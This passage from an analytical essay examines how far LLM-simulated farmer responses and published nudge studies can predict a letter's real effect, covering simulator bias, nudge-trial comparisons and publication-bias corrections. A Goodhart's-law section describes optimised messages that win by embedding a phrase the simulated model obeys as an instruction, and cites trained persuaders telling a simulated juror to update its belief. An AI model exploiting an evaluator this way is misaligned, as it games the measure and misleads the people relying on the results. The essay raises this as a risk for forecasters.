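We can split Hut and Masoero's approximation error into two biases and write a letter's simulated effect as a sum:

simulated effect = true effect + shared bias + letter's own bias + noise

The shared bias is the same for every letter and could arise, for example, because the model agrees too readily with any request. A letter's own bias comes from details that the model and real farmers respond to differently, such as a question in the first line. Noise is the subsampling error, and it is the only term that shrinks when more personas are used.

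Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point, while the simulation's biases on individual letters and its noise each have a standard deviation of 2 points. If the three are unrelated, the correlation between simulated and true effects is 1/√(1 + 4 + 4) = 0.33. Using four times as many personas halves the noise and raises the correlation to 0.41. With infinitely many personas, it would be 1/√5, or 0.45. With 25 letters, the expected human gain therefore can't exceed 0.88 points, compared with 1.97 for a perfect simulator.

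A letter's own bias acts like noise that more personas don't average out. Even with infinitely many personas, no shared bias and an average true effect of 1 point, the best of 25 letters will score 5.4 points in simulation and add 1.9 on people, the same as in the trial of 25 letters on real farmers with a standard error of 2. If the office retested the winner of that trial, it would get about 1.9 and discover its mistake, but repeating the simulation would give 5.4 every time. The shrinkage factor would still be 0.2 if the forecaster included the variance of the biases along with the noise, but estimating that variance requires human data.

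A bias shared by all the letters changes the forecast but not which letter wins. If the simulator adds 8 points to every letter's effect, the winner still adds 1.9 points on people, but its simulated effect rises from 5.4 to 13.4, and the human-to-simulated ratio falls from 0.35 to 0.14. Multiplying the simulated effect by the nudge ratio of 0.16 would give 2.1 points with the shared bias, which is nearly right, and 0.9 without it, which is less than half the true effect. The office could not tell from the record of nudges which of these cases it is in.

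A bias can also make simulated effects too small. In Persson and colleagues' study, GPT-4o mini correctly predicted that questions in headlines would reduce clicks, but by only 0.045 percentage points, or 39 percent of the human effect. The gap was statistically significant even after averaging ten answers per headline. Correcting the predictions with recorded clicks brought them closer to the human effect, and with the two more flexible correction methods the remaining gap was within sampling error. Unlike the winning letters, these headlines were not selected by the simulator, so the gap shows its bias without an added winner's curse.

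### When the search leaves ordinary messages behind

*Sampling with Costs* (2015) defines the gain from a search as the value of the best item minus the cost of evaluating all the candidates, so at some point it is better to stop. Testing messages on simulated farmers costs so little that a developer has hardly any such reason to stop. The selection formula seems to justify a longer search, since m(k) keeps rising with k. But the formula relies on a correlation measured on ordinary messages, and a long search may select messages so different that the correlation no longer holds.

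Goodhart's law describes the risk that a measure stops being reliable once people start optimising for it (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*). Here the measure is the simulated effect, the goal is the effect on people, and the discrepancy is the difference between them.

How much harm optimisation does depends largely on the most extreme discrepancies between the measure and the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the discrepancies follow a normal distribution, where very large ones are rare, the correlation between measure and goal fades only slowly as selection becomes stricter. Heavy-tailed discrepancies, where extreme values are much more common, are far more dangerous. In one such case, selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously*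 (2025), optimisation stays useful if the goal has a heavier tail than the discrepancy, but becomes useless and then harmful as the discrepancy's tail grows heavier.

A heavy tail can come from a single trick. Suppose one letter in 100 contains a phrase that the farmer model obeys as an instruction, which gives the letter a higher score than any ordinary letter could get. The phrase has no effect on people, so the letter is only average for them. With a correlation of 0.61 among the ordinary letters, the office gets these results:

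| Letters searched | Chance that a trick letter wins | Expected human gain | Expected gain if the trick costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22% | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| 250 | 92% | 0.14 | −0.78 |

The longer search wipes out most of the gain, or does harm if the phrase deters farmers, although the selection formula predicts that the gain should rise from 1.20 to 1.72 points. A validation study of 25 ordinary letters could easily miss this problem. An evolutionary search like ECHO-MIMIC's may be even more vulnerable than this example, because it copies phrases from high-scoring letters into the next generation.

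No one has shown that real searches follow these invented odds, but there are signs of the problem. Wei and colleagues trained prosecutors on a simulated juror, and the prosecutors learned to tell the juror to update its belief, which looks very much like such a trick. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that simulated receivers may not respond as people do, and they have not checked whether training changes larger models in the same way.

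*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It compares an ordinary prompted language model with a simulated listener whose beliefs are stored in a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that each argument raises or lowers. On a scale from 0 to 1, a naive persuader moved the ordinary model's belief 0.076 towards the persuader's side and the network's 0.069 away from it. The two listeners also ranked leading models differently as persuaders, so the message a developer ends up with could depend on which listener they optimise against. A judge rated how human the responses seemed, giving the network 81 out of 100, real people 80 and the ordinary model 65. But the judge was also a language model, so these scores are weak evidence that the network would choose the message that works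 best on people.

Nudge trials are much less exposed to Goodhart's law. A team typically writes a few letters and counts what people do, so the difference between the measure and the goal is mostly sampling noise, which is approximately normally distributed. We could learn little from even a long record of such trials about what happens when a program searches hundreds of texts for whatever shifts a model's responses.

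### A different outcome, reader or place

An effect can also shrink without selection, even when the simulator accurately predicts what readers say. Suppose a letter raises the share of farmers who say they would sign up by 10 percentage points, both in simulation and among real farmers who read it. If half of the farmers open the envelope, and 40 percent of the additional farmers who say they would sign up return the form, sign-ups rise by 10 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 2 percentage points. The human-to-simulated ratio is 0.2, and improving the model's predictions of what readers say would not change it.

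Nudges lose effect in this way too. When a reminder that volunteers read in a laboratory is sent by post, some people will not read it. Simulations are an extreme case because the message is part of the prompt, so a simulated farmer cannot miss it.

A letter that raises farmers' stated interest may not raise sign-ups, even though interested farmers sign up more often. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes this problem at online companies, which often judge a change by a quick measure instead of a slow one such as whether users stay. A change can improve the quick measure without improving the slow one, even when the two are strongly correlated. For example, an alarming headline on the envelope might get more letters opened without getting any more farmers to sign up. The paper recommends choosing the quick measure that would have led to the best decisions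 in past experiments.

Persson and colleagues state a condition for correcting such gaps with human data. Once we know a person's profile and the simulated response, also knowing which message they received must not help us predict what they do. A letter that works because farmers recognise a local vet's signature would break this condition if the model had no information about the vet. The correction must also carry over from the people and messages in the human data to new ones. If the office cares whether farmers keep their margins for five years, it needs a second set of assumptions to infer lasting behaviour from sign-ups.

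A new setting can also make an effect larger. A reminder may work better a week before a deadline than it did in a trial held months earlier, so a change of setting doesn't always shift the effect in the same direction or by the same amount.

Different combinations of these causes can produce the same ratio. Suppose a nudge's replication ratio of 0.2 is the product of 0.4 from the publication filter and 0.5 from a loss of attention. If the simulated letter will lose attention to the same degree, the office should apply the 0.5 but not the 0.4, because no journal selected the simulated result. It also needs a correction for the simulator's own biases, which a nudge trial can't provide. But comparing journal averages with government averages gives only the 0.2, not the two factors behind it.

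## Nudges in journals and in large trials

DellaVigna and Linos tried to separate the causes of their 0.16 ratio, and their breakdown is more useful to a forecaster than the ratio itself.

### Two collections of trials

More than 200 public teams, often called nudge units, apply behavioural science to government services. Two of the largest in the United States gave DellaVigna and Linos the results of every trial the units had run since 2015. The Office of Evaluation Sciences works with federal agencies, and the North American branch of the Behavioural Insights Team worked mostly with cities. In one trial, members of the armed forces got a simpler, personalised email asking them to re-enrol in a savings plan. Researchers had written up only 13 percent of the trials as papers, so journals had little chance to filter the results.

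The two units had run 165 trials. DellaVigna and Linos left out 13 without random assignment, 15 without a clear control group, 3 with financial incentives and 8 whose outcome was not a yes or no. They also left out two nudges that changed a default. This left 126 trials of 241 nudges, covering 23.5 million people. For the journal sample, they took 102 studies from two earlier reviews to avoid hand-picking papers. Applying the same rules left 26 trials of 74 nudges, covering 505,337 people.

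A few very large effects pull up both the journal average of 8.7 points and the government average of 1.4. The medians were 4.1 and 0.5 points, and three quarters of the government nudges had measured effects of 1.4 points or less. DellaVigna and Linos fit the government trials well by assuming two groups, one with 78 percent of the trials and an average effect of 0.35 points, the other with an average of 5.1. The agricultural office would be unwise to treat 1.4 points as the likely result for a single letter, because most letters have almost no effect and a few have a large one.

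### Small trials and selective publication

The median journal nudge reached 484 people, and the median government nudge reached 10,006. The smallest effect detectable with 80 percent power was 6.3 percentage points for the median journal nudge and 0.8 points for the median government nudge. Estimates from small trials are noisy, so publishing mainly significant results can exaggerate the effects, and the journal papers show signs of this selection. DellaVigna and Linos took the most significant nudge in each paper. In nine papers, its estimated effect was between 1.96 and 2.96 standard errors from zero, just past the usual significance threshold, while in only two was it between 0.96 and 1.96. The government trials showed no such jump at the threshold.

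DellaVigna and Linos then fitted a model that allows for the spread of true effects, the precision of each trial and the chance that a paper with no significant result gets published. They estimate that such a paper is a tenth as likely to be published as one with a significant result. Without this selection, they estimate, the average journal effect would be 3.9 points instead of 8.7, so selection accounts for 66 percent of the gap between journals and government. When the model also includes the kind of nudge, selection accounts for 77 percent of the gap and the kind of nudge for about 20 percent. They conclude that selective publication explains about 70 percent of the gap and differences between the nudges most of the rest, though the split depends on the details of the model. In their 2020 draft, they had put the corrected average at 3.2 points and concluded that publication bias could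 account for the whole gap.

Academic involvement explains little. Federal trials with a university researcher on the team averaged 0.98 points, slightly less than the rest. Publication by itself doesn't produce effects as large as those in the journals either. In the *Supplement to "RCTs to Scale"* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos list 16 government trials that became papers. Significant results were over-represented among them, but their average effect was 0.97 points.

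Journals may favour lucky results, which shrink when someone repeats the trial, or nudges that really work better. DellaVigna and Linos can't measure these two kinds of selection separately, because the government trials did not repeat the published nudges. But one of their simulations suggests that selection of better nudges matters a good deal. With trials as small as those in journals, selection raises the average effect from 3.8 to 7.3 points. With trials as precise as the government's, it still raises the average to 6.3, and luck can explain little of that increase. The corrected figure of 3.9 is therefore an average over all the nudges that academics tried, and the ones that reached journals would probably do better in a repeat.

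### What remains of the discount

Suppose we remove the 70 percent of the gap that DellaVigna and Linos attribute to selective publication:

adjusted ratio = 1.4 / (8.7 − 0.7 × 7.3) = 1.4 / 3.6 ≈ 0.39

This ratio is calculated from the paper's figures, and DellaVigna and Linos do not report it. It would be 0.36 with 66 percent in place of 70, and 0.45 with 77 percent. The table lists it with other ratios from the same trials.

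| Comparison | Journals | Government | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median effect | 4.1 points | 0.5 points | 0.12 |
| Average effect | 8.7 points | 1.4 points | 0.16 |
| Average effect relative to control take-up | 33.4% | 8.0% | 0.24 |
| Average effect, less 70% of the gap | 3.6 points | 1.4 points | 0.39 |
| Average log odds ratio | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

The last row uses odds, meaning the share who act divided by the share who don't. A rise from 1 to 2 percent and a rise from 33 to 50 percent both roughly double the odds, so nudges that start from very low take-up look stronger in odds than in percentage points.

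If a fifth of real farmers would have signed up anyway, the office's simulated rise from 20 to 30 percent translates to between 120 and about 500 extra sign-ups, depending on which of these ratios is used. The choice of ratio affects the estimate more than most refinements of the simulation would.

Even 0.39 may be too low for the office. If it posts the same letter it simulated, the part of the gap that comes from different kinds of nudge shouldn't count either. In the second version of the model, selection and the kind of nudge together account for about 98 percent of the gap. Removing both leaves a journal average of about 1.5 points and a ratio of about 0.9. On these estimates, very little of the gap is an effect that any message would lose when moved from a study to a mass mailing. But the estimates are rough. The standard errors on the two shares are 19 and 14 percentage points, and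 the corrected journal average of 3.9 points is not significantly different from the government average of 1.4.

### Bananas, chefs and letters

Critics have criticised the comparison for mixing unlike interventions. In *Meaningless Means #2*, a post on their blog Data Colada, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2022) examined the papers with the largest journal effects. The top three effects came from a Swedish supermarket, where someone dressed as an employee told shoppers about organic bananas. When the message was that organic bananas cost no more than other brands, their share of sales was 76 percent, compared with 25 percent in the control data, which came from the previous week. A change in price or ripeness could therefore explain some of the difference.

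The fourth largest effect came from a study by Brian Wansink, whom Cornell University had found guilty of research misconduct. The seventh came from a study of school cafeterias, which compared schools that had both a nudge and a professional chef with schools that had neither. The study did not adjust for a large pre-existing difference between the schools, and subtracting that difference cuts the effect from 27 points to 5. Simonsohn and colleagues also doubt that an average over such different studies means anything. The environmental nudges, for example, included the bananas, stickers against junk mail, and a carbon fee for economists travelling to a conference.

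In their *Response to "Meaningless Means #2"*, DellaVigna and Linos largely accept these criticisms. They rechecked the top half of the journal effects and found one more trial they would rather have excluded. Without the three studies the blog criticised, the journal average falls to 6.4 points, still more than four times the government average, and the raw ratio rises from 0.16 to 0.22. They did not re-estimate how much of this smaller gap selection explains, but if the share were still 70 percent, the adjusted ratio would be 0.48.

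DellaVigna and Linos defend the journal sample as showing what people who read about nudges will come to believe. They add that the government trials are much more alike, since almost all of them test a change in what a government writes to its citizens. That defence works for a study of researchers' beliefs, but it doesn't make the ratio a good way to discount the expected effect of a letter. In the journal sample, 28 percent of the nudges took place in person, compared with less than 1 percent in the government sample. The average effects, in percentage points, look very different when sorted by medium.

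| Medium | Journals | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | 1.7 (4 trials) | 2.4 (44 trials) |
| Email | 3.8 (6 trials) | 1.1 (47 trials) |
| Postcard | 10.5 (1 trial) | 0.8 (22 trials) |
| In person | 14.8 (5 trials) | 3.1 (2 trials) |

Government letters did slightly better than the letters in journals. Four journal trials are far too few to show that letters work better at scale, and the two sets of letters had different purposes. Still, this row is the closest to what the office is about to do, and it does not support multiplying by 0.16.

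### Which people and which outcome

Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Nudges*, offer another explanation for part of the gap. They combined 123 trials, 65 by academics and 58 by a government agency, and again found larger effects in the academic ones, by 5.7 points on average. The academic trials also had easier conditions. Control take-up was 14 points higher, which suggests more willing participants. Academics were also more likely to count behaviour only within a week of the message, or through only one channel, such as donations by post but not online. Adjusting for these differences reduced the gap to 3.0 points. The differences still mattered when Saccardo and colleagues also modelled publication bias.

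One large trial comes close to proving that the outcome measure causes the difference, which comparisons across trials can't do. UCLA Health, a Californian healthcare provider, texted patients asking them to book a COVID-19 vaccination at its own clinics, while a control group got no text. Within four weeks, the text had raised the vaccination rate at UCLA Health by 2.8 percentage points. Across all providers, the state's vaccination register showed a rise of only 1.0 point. After eight weeks, the statewide difference was 0.5 points, which could have been due to chance. Without the text, some of the patients vaccinated at UCLA Health would have gone to another provider, and others would have come a little later.

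The effect after eight weeks is 0.18 times the effect first measured, about the same as the ratio between government and journal nudges. Both measurements come from the same text, patients and trial, so neither publication bias nor the kind of nudge can have contributed to the drop. The agricultural office could similarly overestimate an effect if it counted forms returned in the first week, because some of those farmers would have signed up through an adviser a month later anyway.

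Effects also depend on who receives the message. In the 123 trials, effects grew as take-up in the control group rose to about 30 percent, then declined. Saccardo and colleagues' explanation is that nudges mostly help people who already mean to act but haven't yet. They describe two studies of messages that present a government benefit as something the reader already owns. Among people already using a website to access another benefit, the wording increased the share who started a claim by up to 8.9 percentage points. In a larger trial, reported in 2025, the researchers picked recipients from income records, and the gain was 0.17 percentage points.

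In percentage points, the gain in the larger trial was 0.02 times the gain in the earlier study. But only 0.5 percent of the control group in the larger trial started a claim, compared with 5.1 to 7.4 percent in the earlier study, so the relative gain was between 0.2 and 0.3 times as large. In this case, the relative effect carried over better than the effect in percentage points, but still poorly.

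DellaVigna and Linos excluded defaults, but estimates of their effects have shrunk too. *The Edlin factor strikes again* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, discusses new estimates that cut the estimated effect of automatic saving defaults by 76 percent. In the long run, automatic enrolment raised saving by only 0.6 percent of income. A second default was meant to raise contributions over time, but only 40 percent of the people who had it took the first increase, and more opted out later.

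### First sites and later ones

A programme can also look better in its first locations than in later ones. Home energy reports are letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours', much like the social-proof appeals that worked on simulated farmers. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (2015), the economist Hunt Allcott studied 111 randomised trials of these reports, covering 8.6 million American households. Predictions based on the first 10 sites substantially overstated the energy savings at the next 101, even though he had detailed household data to adjust for differences.

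Power companies in more environmentally minded areas had adopted the reports sooner, and their customers responded more. Companies also started with households that used a lot of energy, so the effect fell as they extended the programme to everyone else. Correcting for publication bias would not remove this decline, because the first ten results were accurate for the places they came from. Similarly, an agricultural office that first tries its letter in the district with the keenest farmers would overestimate its effect in other districts, even though the result was accurate for the first.

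### Many messages in one trial

Megastudies avoid some of these problems by testing many treatments on one population, measuring the same outcome for each, and reporting all of them. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) recommends the method for choosing between policies, since separate trials rarely allow a fair comparison.

The review *Megastudies* describes an early example in which 30 scientists designed 54 four-week programmes to get 61,293 members of an American gym chain to exercise more. The best one raised weekly visits by 27 percent, according to *A Crowdsourced Megastudy of 12 Digital Single-Session Interventions for Depression*. It gave members small rewards for returning after a missed workout, so it was not a nudge in the sense used here. The typical programme did much less. Katherine Milkman and colleagues, who ran the study, reported in 2021 that 45 percent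 of the programmes produced a statistically significant increase. If the members were split equally, each programme had only about 1,100, so part of the winner's lead was probably luck.

A later, much larger trial tested only text messages. Nearly 700,000 Walmart pharmacy patients received one of 22 texts about flu vaccination, or none. Vaccination rates were higher with every text than with no message, by an average of 2.0 percentage points, or 6.8 percent (Milkman and colleagues, 2022). The most effective text told patients twice that a vaccine was waiting for them. In another trial by the same group, texts sent before a doctor's appointment produced an average gain of 5 percent. The best text in that trial was also repeated, and described the vaccine as reserved for the patient.

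These relative gains are close to the 8 percent in the government trials, although the messages and the researchers were different. When researchers report every message they test, gains of 5 to 8 percent seem to be normal for this sort of reminder. The gains may be smaller among reluctant audiences. Saccardo and colleagues note that all the Walmart patients had gotten a flu shot there the year before, and they expect smaller effects in the general population.

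The two vaccination trials also suggest that a ranking of messages can hold in a new setting, since similar wording did best in both. But the difference between the top two messages in such trials can be tiny. If the Walmart patients were split equally, the standard error of the difference between two texts would be nearly 0.4 percentage points, so even 30,000 people per message are too few to tell which of two messages with nearly equal effects works better.

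### Who forecast the government results

Before publishing, DellaVigna and Linos asked 237 people to predict the average effects. The respondents saw three example nudges and knew that about 17 percent of people in the government control groups had acted. The 28 who worked in nudge units gave a median forecast of 1.95 percentage points for the government trials, not far above the actual 1.4. The median was 4.0 among the 66 academics and, according to the supplement, 5.0 among respondents who had never run a field experiment.

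The academics knew the literature, and their median forecast for the journal nudges was 7.0 points, reasonably close to the actual 8.7. They expected government trials to find smaller effects, but they didn't discount the published effects nearly enough. Nudge unit staff had more experience of running trials, including trials that failed, and some may already have known results in the sample.

That experience helped in predicting the average effect of many nudges, but in the Walmart trial neither experts nor lay people predicted which text would work best.

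## Nudge meta-analyses corrected for publication bias

DellaVigna and Linos could compare journal results with a nearly complete record of two nudge units' trials. Most kinds of nudge have no such record, so researchers who combine studies in a meta-analysis try to infer from published results what the unpublished ones would have shown. In the best-known case, different corrections of the same data gave average effects from slightly below zero to d = 0.31.

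### The uncorrected average

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) is a meta-analysis of randomised experiments that tested one nudge technique on individuals and measured a real or hypothetical choice. It excluded nudges combined with education programmes or significant financial incentives. After the team corrected some errors, the dataset contained 447 effects from 212 publications, with an average Cohen's d of 0.43. The blog post *How effective is nudging? #3* reports that the correction updated 50 effect sizes, mostly by small amounts, and removed a few that came from a retracted study.

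A standard conversion turns d into sign-ups:

d = ln(odds ratio) × √3/π

If 20 percent of farmers would sign up without the letter, a d of 0.43 means that 35 percent sign up with it. The agricultural office's simulated rise from 20 to 30 percent is a d of about 0.30. The simulated effect is therefore smaller than the average nudge effect in the published literature, and someone who knew only that literature would not find the result suspicious.

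Mertens and colleagues sorted nudges into three types. Information nudges change how options are described, for example by telling people what their neighbours do. Structure nudges, such as defaults, change how options are arranged. Assistance nudges, such as reminders, help people do what they already intend to. Structure nudges had the largest effects in every domain the team examined.

In the data Mertens and colleagues analysed, small studies tended to report larger effects, which is a common sign of publication bias. The average effect fell to 0.31 when they assumed moderate bias and to 0.08 when they assumed severe bias. They thought the data only partly supported the severe case, and kept the uncorrected average as their main result.

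Bakdash and Marusich (2022), in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, thought the bias was worse than moderate. In most domains the effects stop abruptly near zero, as if someone had removed the unfavourable results, while a few are very large. Those few raise the average so much that 63 percent of the effects lie below it.

### How the corrections work

A selection model assumes that the chance of publication depends on a study's result. Suppose journals contain 80 trials. In 60 of them the effect is significant and averages 0.5, and in the other 20 it is not significant and averages 0.1. The plain average is 0.40. If journals publish non-significant results only a quarter as often as significant ones, those 20 trials stand for 80, and the corrected average is

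(60 × 0.5 + 80 × 0.1) / 140 = 0.27

Researchers can assume a publication rate for non-significant results, as Mertens and colleagues did, or estimate it. To estimate it, they assume a shape for the distribution of true effects, usually normal, and calculate how many non-significant results should have come from trials of these sizes. If journals contain a quarter of that number, the estimated rate is a quarter. If the assumed shape is wrong, the estimated rate will be wrong too.

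Another method relies on the fact that selective publication exaggerates small trials most, which makes published effects rise with the standard error. The precision-effect test, or PET, fits a straight line through the results and extends it to a standard error of zero, where a trial would have no noise. If trials with a standard error of 0.3 average d = 0.65 and trials with a standard error of 0.1 average d = 0.25, the line drops by 0.2 for every 0.1 of standard error and reaches d = 0.05 at zero. A variant called PEESE uses the square of the standard error instead and gives d = 0.20 for the same two points.

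Both versions of the regression can remove real differences between small and large trials along with the bias. A researcher with 40 participants can deliver a nudge in person, while one with 40,000 has to send an email, so small trials may have larger effects even without publication bias.

Robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA) combines many models instead of relying on one method. The models differ in whether they assume an average effect of zero, whether they allow the true effect to vary between studies (heterogeneity), and what form of publication bias they assume. RoBMA weights each model according to how well it predicted the data, and the final estimate is the weighted average. It also gives a Bayes factor (BF₀₁), which is how many times more probable the data are if the average effect is zero than if it is not.

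### Estimates near zero

*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) applied RoBMA to the corrected data and got an average d of 0.04. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) tried three other corrections: a selection model with an estimated publication rate, an average of only the trials with adequate power, and trim and fill, which adds mirror images of results that seem to be missing. The table converts each average into the share of farmers who would sign up, starting from 20 percent.

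| Correction | Average d | Share signing up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 35.3% |
| Selection model, moderate bias assumed | 0.31 | 30.5% |
| RoBMA, most precise result from each study | 0.11 | 23.4% |
| Selection model, severe bias assumed | 0.08 | 22.4% |
| Trim and fill | 0.08 | 22.4% |
| Adequately powered trials only | 0.07 | 22.1% |
| RoBMA, all results | 0.04 | 21.2% |
| Selection model, bias estimated | −0.01 | 19.7% |

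All the corrections except the one that assumes moderate bias cut the average effect by roughly three quarters or more. Their estimates of how much a letter would raise sign-ups still range from zero to three percentage points, a difference of more than 300 sign-ups among 10,000 farmers.

The 0.04 combines models in which the average effect is zero with models in which it is not, so it is easy to misread as a measurement of a tiny effect. The Bayes factor was 0.95, which means the data fit both kinds of model about equally well. If both start out equally likely, about half the weight goes to exactly zero and the rest to models whose average is about 0.08. When the analysis uses only the most precise result from each study, the evidence leans weakly towards an effect.

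The results by type are more discouraging for a letter. After correcting for publication bias, Maier and colleagues found that the average effect of information nudges fell from 0.25 to 0.00, with a Bayes factor of 34 in favour of a zero average. Assistance nudges fell from 0.22 to 0.01, with a Bayes factor of 9. Structure nudges still averaged 0.12, but the interval ran from 0 to 0.43 and the evidence was inconclusive. A letter that mentions the neighbours is an information nudge and a reminder is an assistance nudge, so the office's likely messages are of the two types with the weakest averages.

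Many nudges could work even if the average effect is zero. Maier and colleagues found evidence that effects vary within every type of nudge and within every domain except finance. Szaszi and colleagues emphasise this variation more than the average. They calculate that, if publication bias is severe, 95 percent of true effects lie within 1.00 of the average of 0.08, though uneven publication bias may account for some of that spread.

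### Whether the average means anything

In another Data Colada post, *Meaningless Means #1*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2022) reject both the corrected averages and the uncorrected one. They looked up the studies with the largest and smallest effects among reminders and among food nudges. The largest reminder effect came from a trial of 46 adolescents, some of whom received texts about going to bed on time. The texts had no significant effect overall, but among the 20 white participants, those who received them slept longer (d = 1.18). The meta-analysis included only the result for those 20. Mertens and colleagues had asked the original researchers for the other participants' results but got no reply.

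The largest food effect, a d of 3.08, came from a cafeteria where customers ate more pasta on days when portions were 50% larger. Barbara Rolls, who ran the study, told the bloggers that it involved no nudge. The lowest food effect, −0.24, came from a menu that listed vegetarian dishes in a separate section. Fewer people chose them, as the researchers had expected, so the effect could equally have been counted as positive.

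The bloggers argue that an average of unlike nudges can be meaningless even when there is no heterogeneity. If one structure is 2 storeys high and another is 2 metres high, the average is 2 and the spread is zero, but the number is useless. They also find it implausible that every financial nudge has the same effect of zero, since that group includes both a default for car insurance and a reminder that borrowers had signed an honour code. Publication bias can make the published average too high, but they point out that researchers may not bother to test nudges that obviously work, which would make it too low.

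Maier and colleagues' *Rejoinder*, on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, concedes part of this. They would now put "No Overall Evidence" in their title, and they agree that good practice would not pool such different nudges. They had used the collection that Mertens and colleagues assembled. But they argue that an average is still needed to judge any single study, and they use the sleep reminders to show why. Their corrected reminder category has an average of 0.005 and a standard deviation of true effects of 0.117. A trial of 20 people with a d of 1.18 has a standard error of about 0.48, so the shrinkage factor is

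0.117² / (0.117² + 0.48²) = 0.056

and the expected true effect is 0.005 + 0.056 × 1.175 = 0.07.

A sample of 20 teenagers is too small to justify forecasting an effect of 1.18, so some shrinkage is clearly right, but the result depends on which group of nudges the estimate is shrunk towards. For all nudges together, the average is 0.04 and the *Rejoinder* gives a corrected standard deviation of 0.321. The same formula then yields a shrinkage factor of 0.31 and an expected effect of 0.39, more than five times as large. Someone has to judge which nudges are similar enough to learn from, because this can't be determined statistically. For a posted reminder, a group of other reminders is easier to defend than one that includes larger servings of pasta.

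### The missing negative effects

The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack raised a different objection in *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a post on his blog Replication Index. Of the effects that Mertens and colleagues collected, 91 percent are positive. But the models' normal distribution, with an average of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.321, implies that about 45 percent of nudges have a true effect below zero. Both figures can be right only if researchers found a great many negative effects and did not publish them.

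Some failures may have gone unpublished, but the published record would look the same without any hidden failures if most nudges do a little good, a few do a lot and very few do harm. Suppose every working nudge has an effect of 0.3 and every harmful one −0.3, with no sampling error.

| | Many hidden failures | Few failures |
|---|---|---|
| Nudges that work | 500 | 500 |
| Nudges that backfire | 500 | 50 |
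| Published successes | 500 | 500 |
| Published failures | 50 | 50 |
| Share of published effects that are positive | 91% | 91% |
| True average of all nudges | 0 | 0.25 |

A reader who saw only the journals would see the same 550 results in both cases. A selection model that assumes a symmetric distribution will give the left column, because a symmetric distribution centred on zero has as many failures as successes. So the near-zero average comes partly from the data and partly from an assumption that can't be tested with the data.

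Schimmack therefore used a method called z-curve, which does not require a normal distribution, and fitted it to the positive results alone. He estimates an average true effect of 0.37 (95 percent interval 0.14 to 0.60) for all positive results, including non-significant ones that may be missing, and 0.60 for the significant ones. He expects about 72 percent of the significant positive results to be significant again in an exact repeat.

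These figures are consistent with an average of 0.04. Maier and colleagues estimate the average effect of every nudge tried, including those that backfired, while Schimmack estimates the average for nudges that gave positive results. The positive half of any distribution centred on zero has a positive average, and Schimmack calculates that the RoBMA model implies 0.26 for that half. An office can't know before posting a letter whether it will work or backfire, so it could use 0.37 as its estimate only if backfiring were rare, which is disputed.

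The government trials offer evidence from outside the journals. Their average log odds ratio of 0.27 converts to a d of about 0.15, and they had the lopsided pattern of many tiny effects and a few large ones. *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports an uncorrected average of 0.23 for preregistered nudge studies, in which researchers commit to an analysis plan in advance. Both figures lie between 0.04 and 0.37 and favour a small positive average over zero, although the nudges in these collections are not the same ones that Mertens and colleagues combined.

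### Climate messages without incentives

The studies most similar to a letter about field margins tried to change environmental behaviour without paying people. Nisa, Bélanger and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-analysis of randomised controlled trials testing behavioural interventions to promote household action*, compiled 144 effects from 91 field studies of behaviours such as saving energy, recycling and reusing hotel towels. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reanalysed these effects with a version of RoBMA that allows for several results from the same study.

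With the desired change counted as positive, the average effect was small before correction, at 0.093, and 0.000 after it. The Bayes factor in favour of zero was 63.5, which gives a 98.4 percent probability that the average is exactly zero. This is much stronger evidence for zero than Maier and colleagues found for nudges in general. The effects varied little between studies, with a standard deviation of 0.04.

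The conclusion depends almost entirely on PET, which received nearly all the model weight. When Hardaker and colleagues left out PET and PEESE and relied on selection models, the average effect rose to 0.064 and the Bayes factor fell to 0.78, which is inconclusive. They conclude that small trials may have had larger effects for reasons other than publication bias. For recycling, the average effect is 0.020 with PET and PEESE and 0.439 without them.

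The results for particular kinds of message are more useful to the office than the overall average.

| Kind of intervention | Effects | Uncorrected d | RoBMA | RoBMA without PET and PEESE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 53 | 0.048 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Social comparison | 32 | 0.077 | 0.008 | 0.021 |
| Appeals | 10 | 0.266 | 0.019 | 0.039 |
| Commitment | 10 | 0.426 | 0.093 | 0.213 |
| Nudges | 11 | 0.352 | 0.169 | 0.186 |

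Nisa and colleagues use "nudges" for a separate group that excludes information and social comparison. Its corrected average is the largest in the table, but it comes from 11 effects and its interval runs from 0 to 0.45. For social comparison, which worked so well on simulated farmers, the corrected d of 0.008 would mean about 0.2 extra sign-ups per 100 farmers if 20 would have signed up anyway. Without PET and PEESE, it would mean about 0.6.

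Before correction, the average effect was also much larger in studies of volunteers (0.278) than in the other studies (0.040). The smaller figure is the better guide for a letter sent to every farmer on a register, because it reaches people who did not volunteer.

Trials with more than 500 people per group had an average effect of 0.028 before correction for publication bias and 0.021 after. Hardaker and colleagues calculate that detecting an effect of 0.028 with 80 percent power requires at least 40,100 people, and only 8 of the 17 estimates from large trials came from samples that large. Even a trial using all 10,000 of the office's farmers could not reliably distinguish such an effect from zero.

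A letter could be less effective with farmers than with households, because setting aside land costs more than reusing a towel. It could also be more effective, if farmers read official post more carefully than householders do. *Field interventions for climate change mitigation behaviors* (Bergquist, Thiel and colleagues, 2023) combined 10 meta-analyses and found a larger average effect, 0.31, but this was not corrected for publication bias and some of the interventions included incentives.

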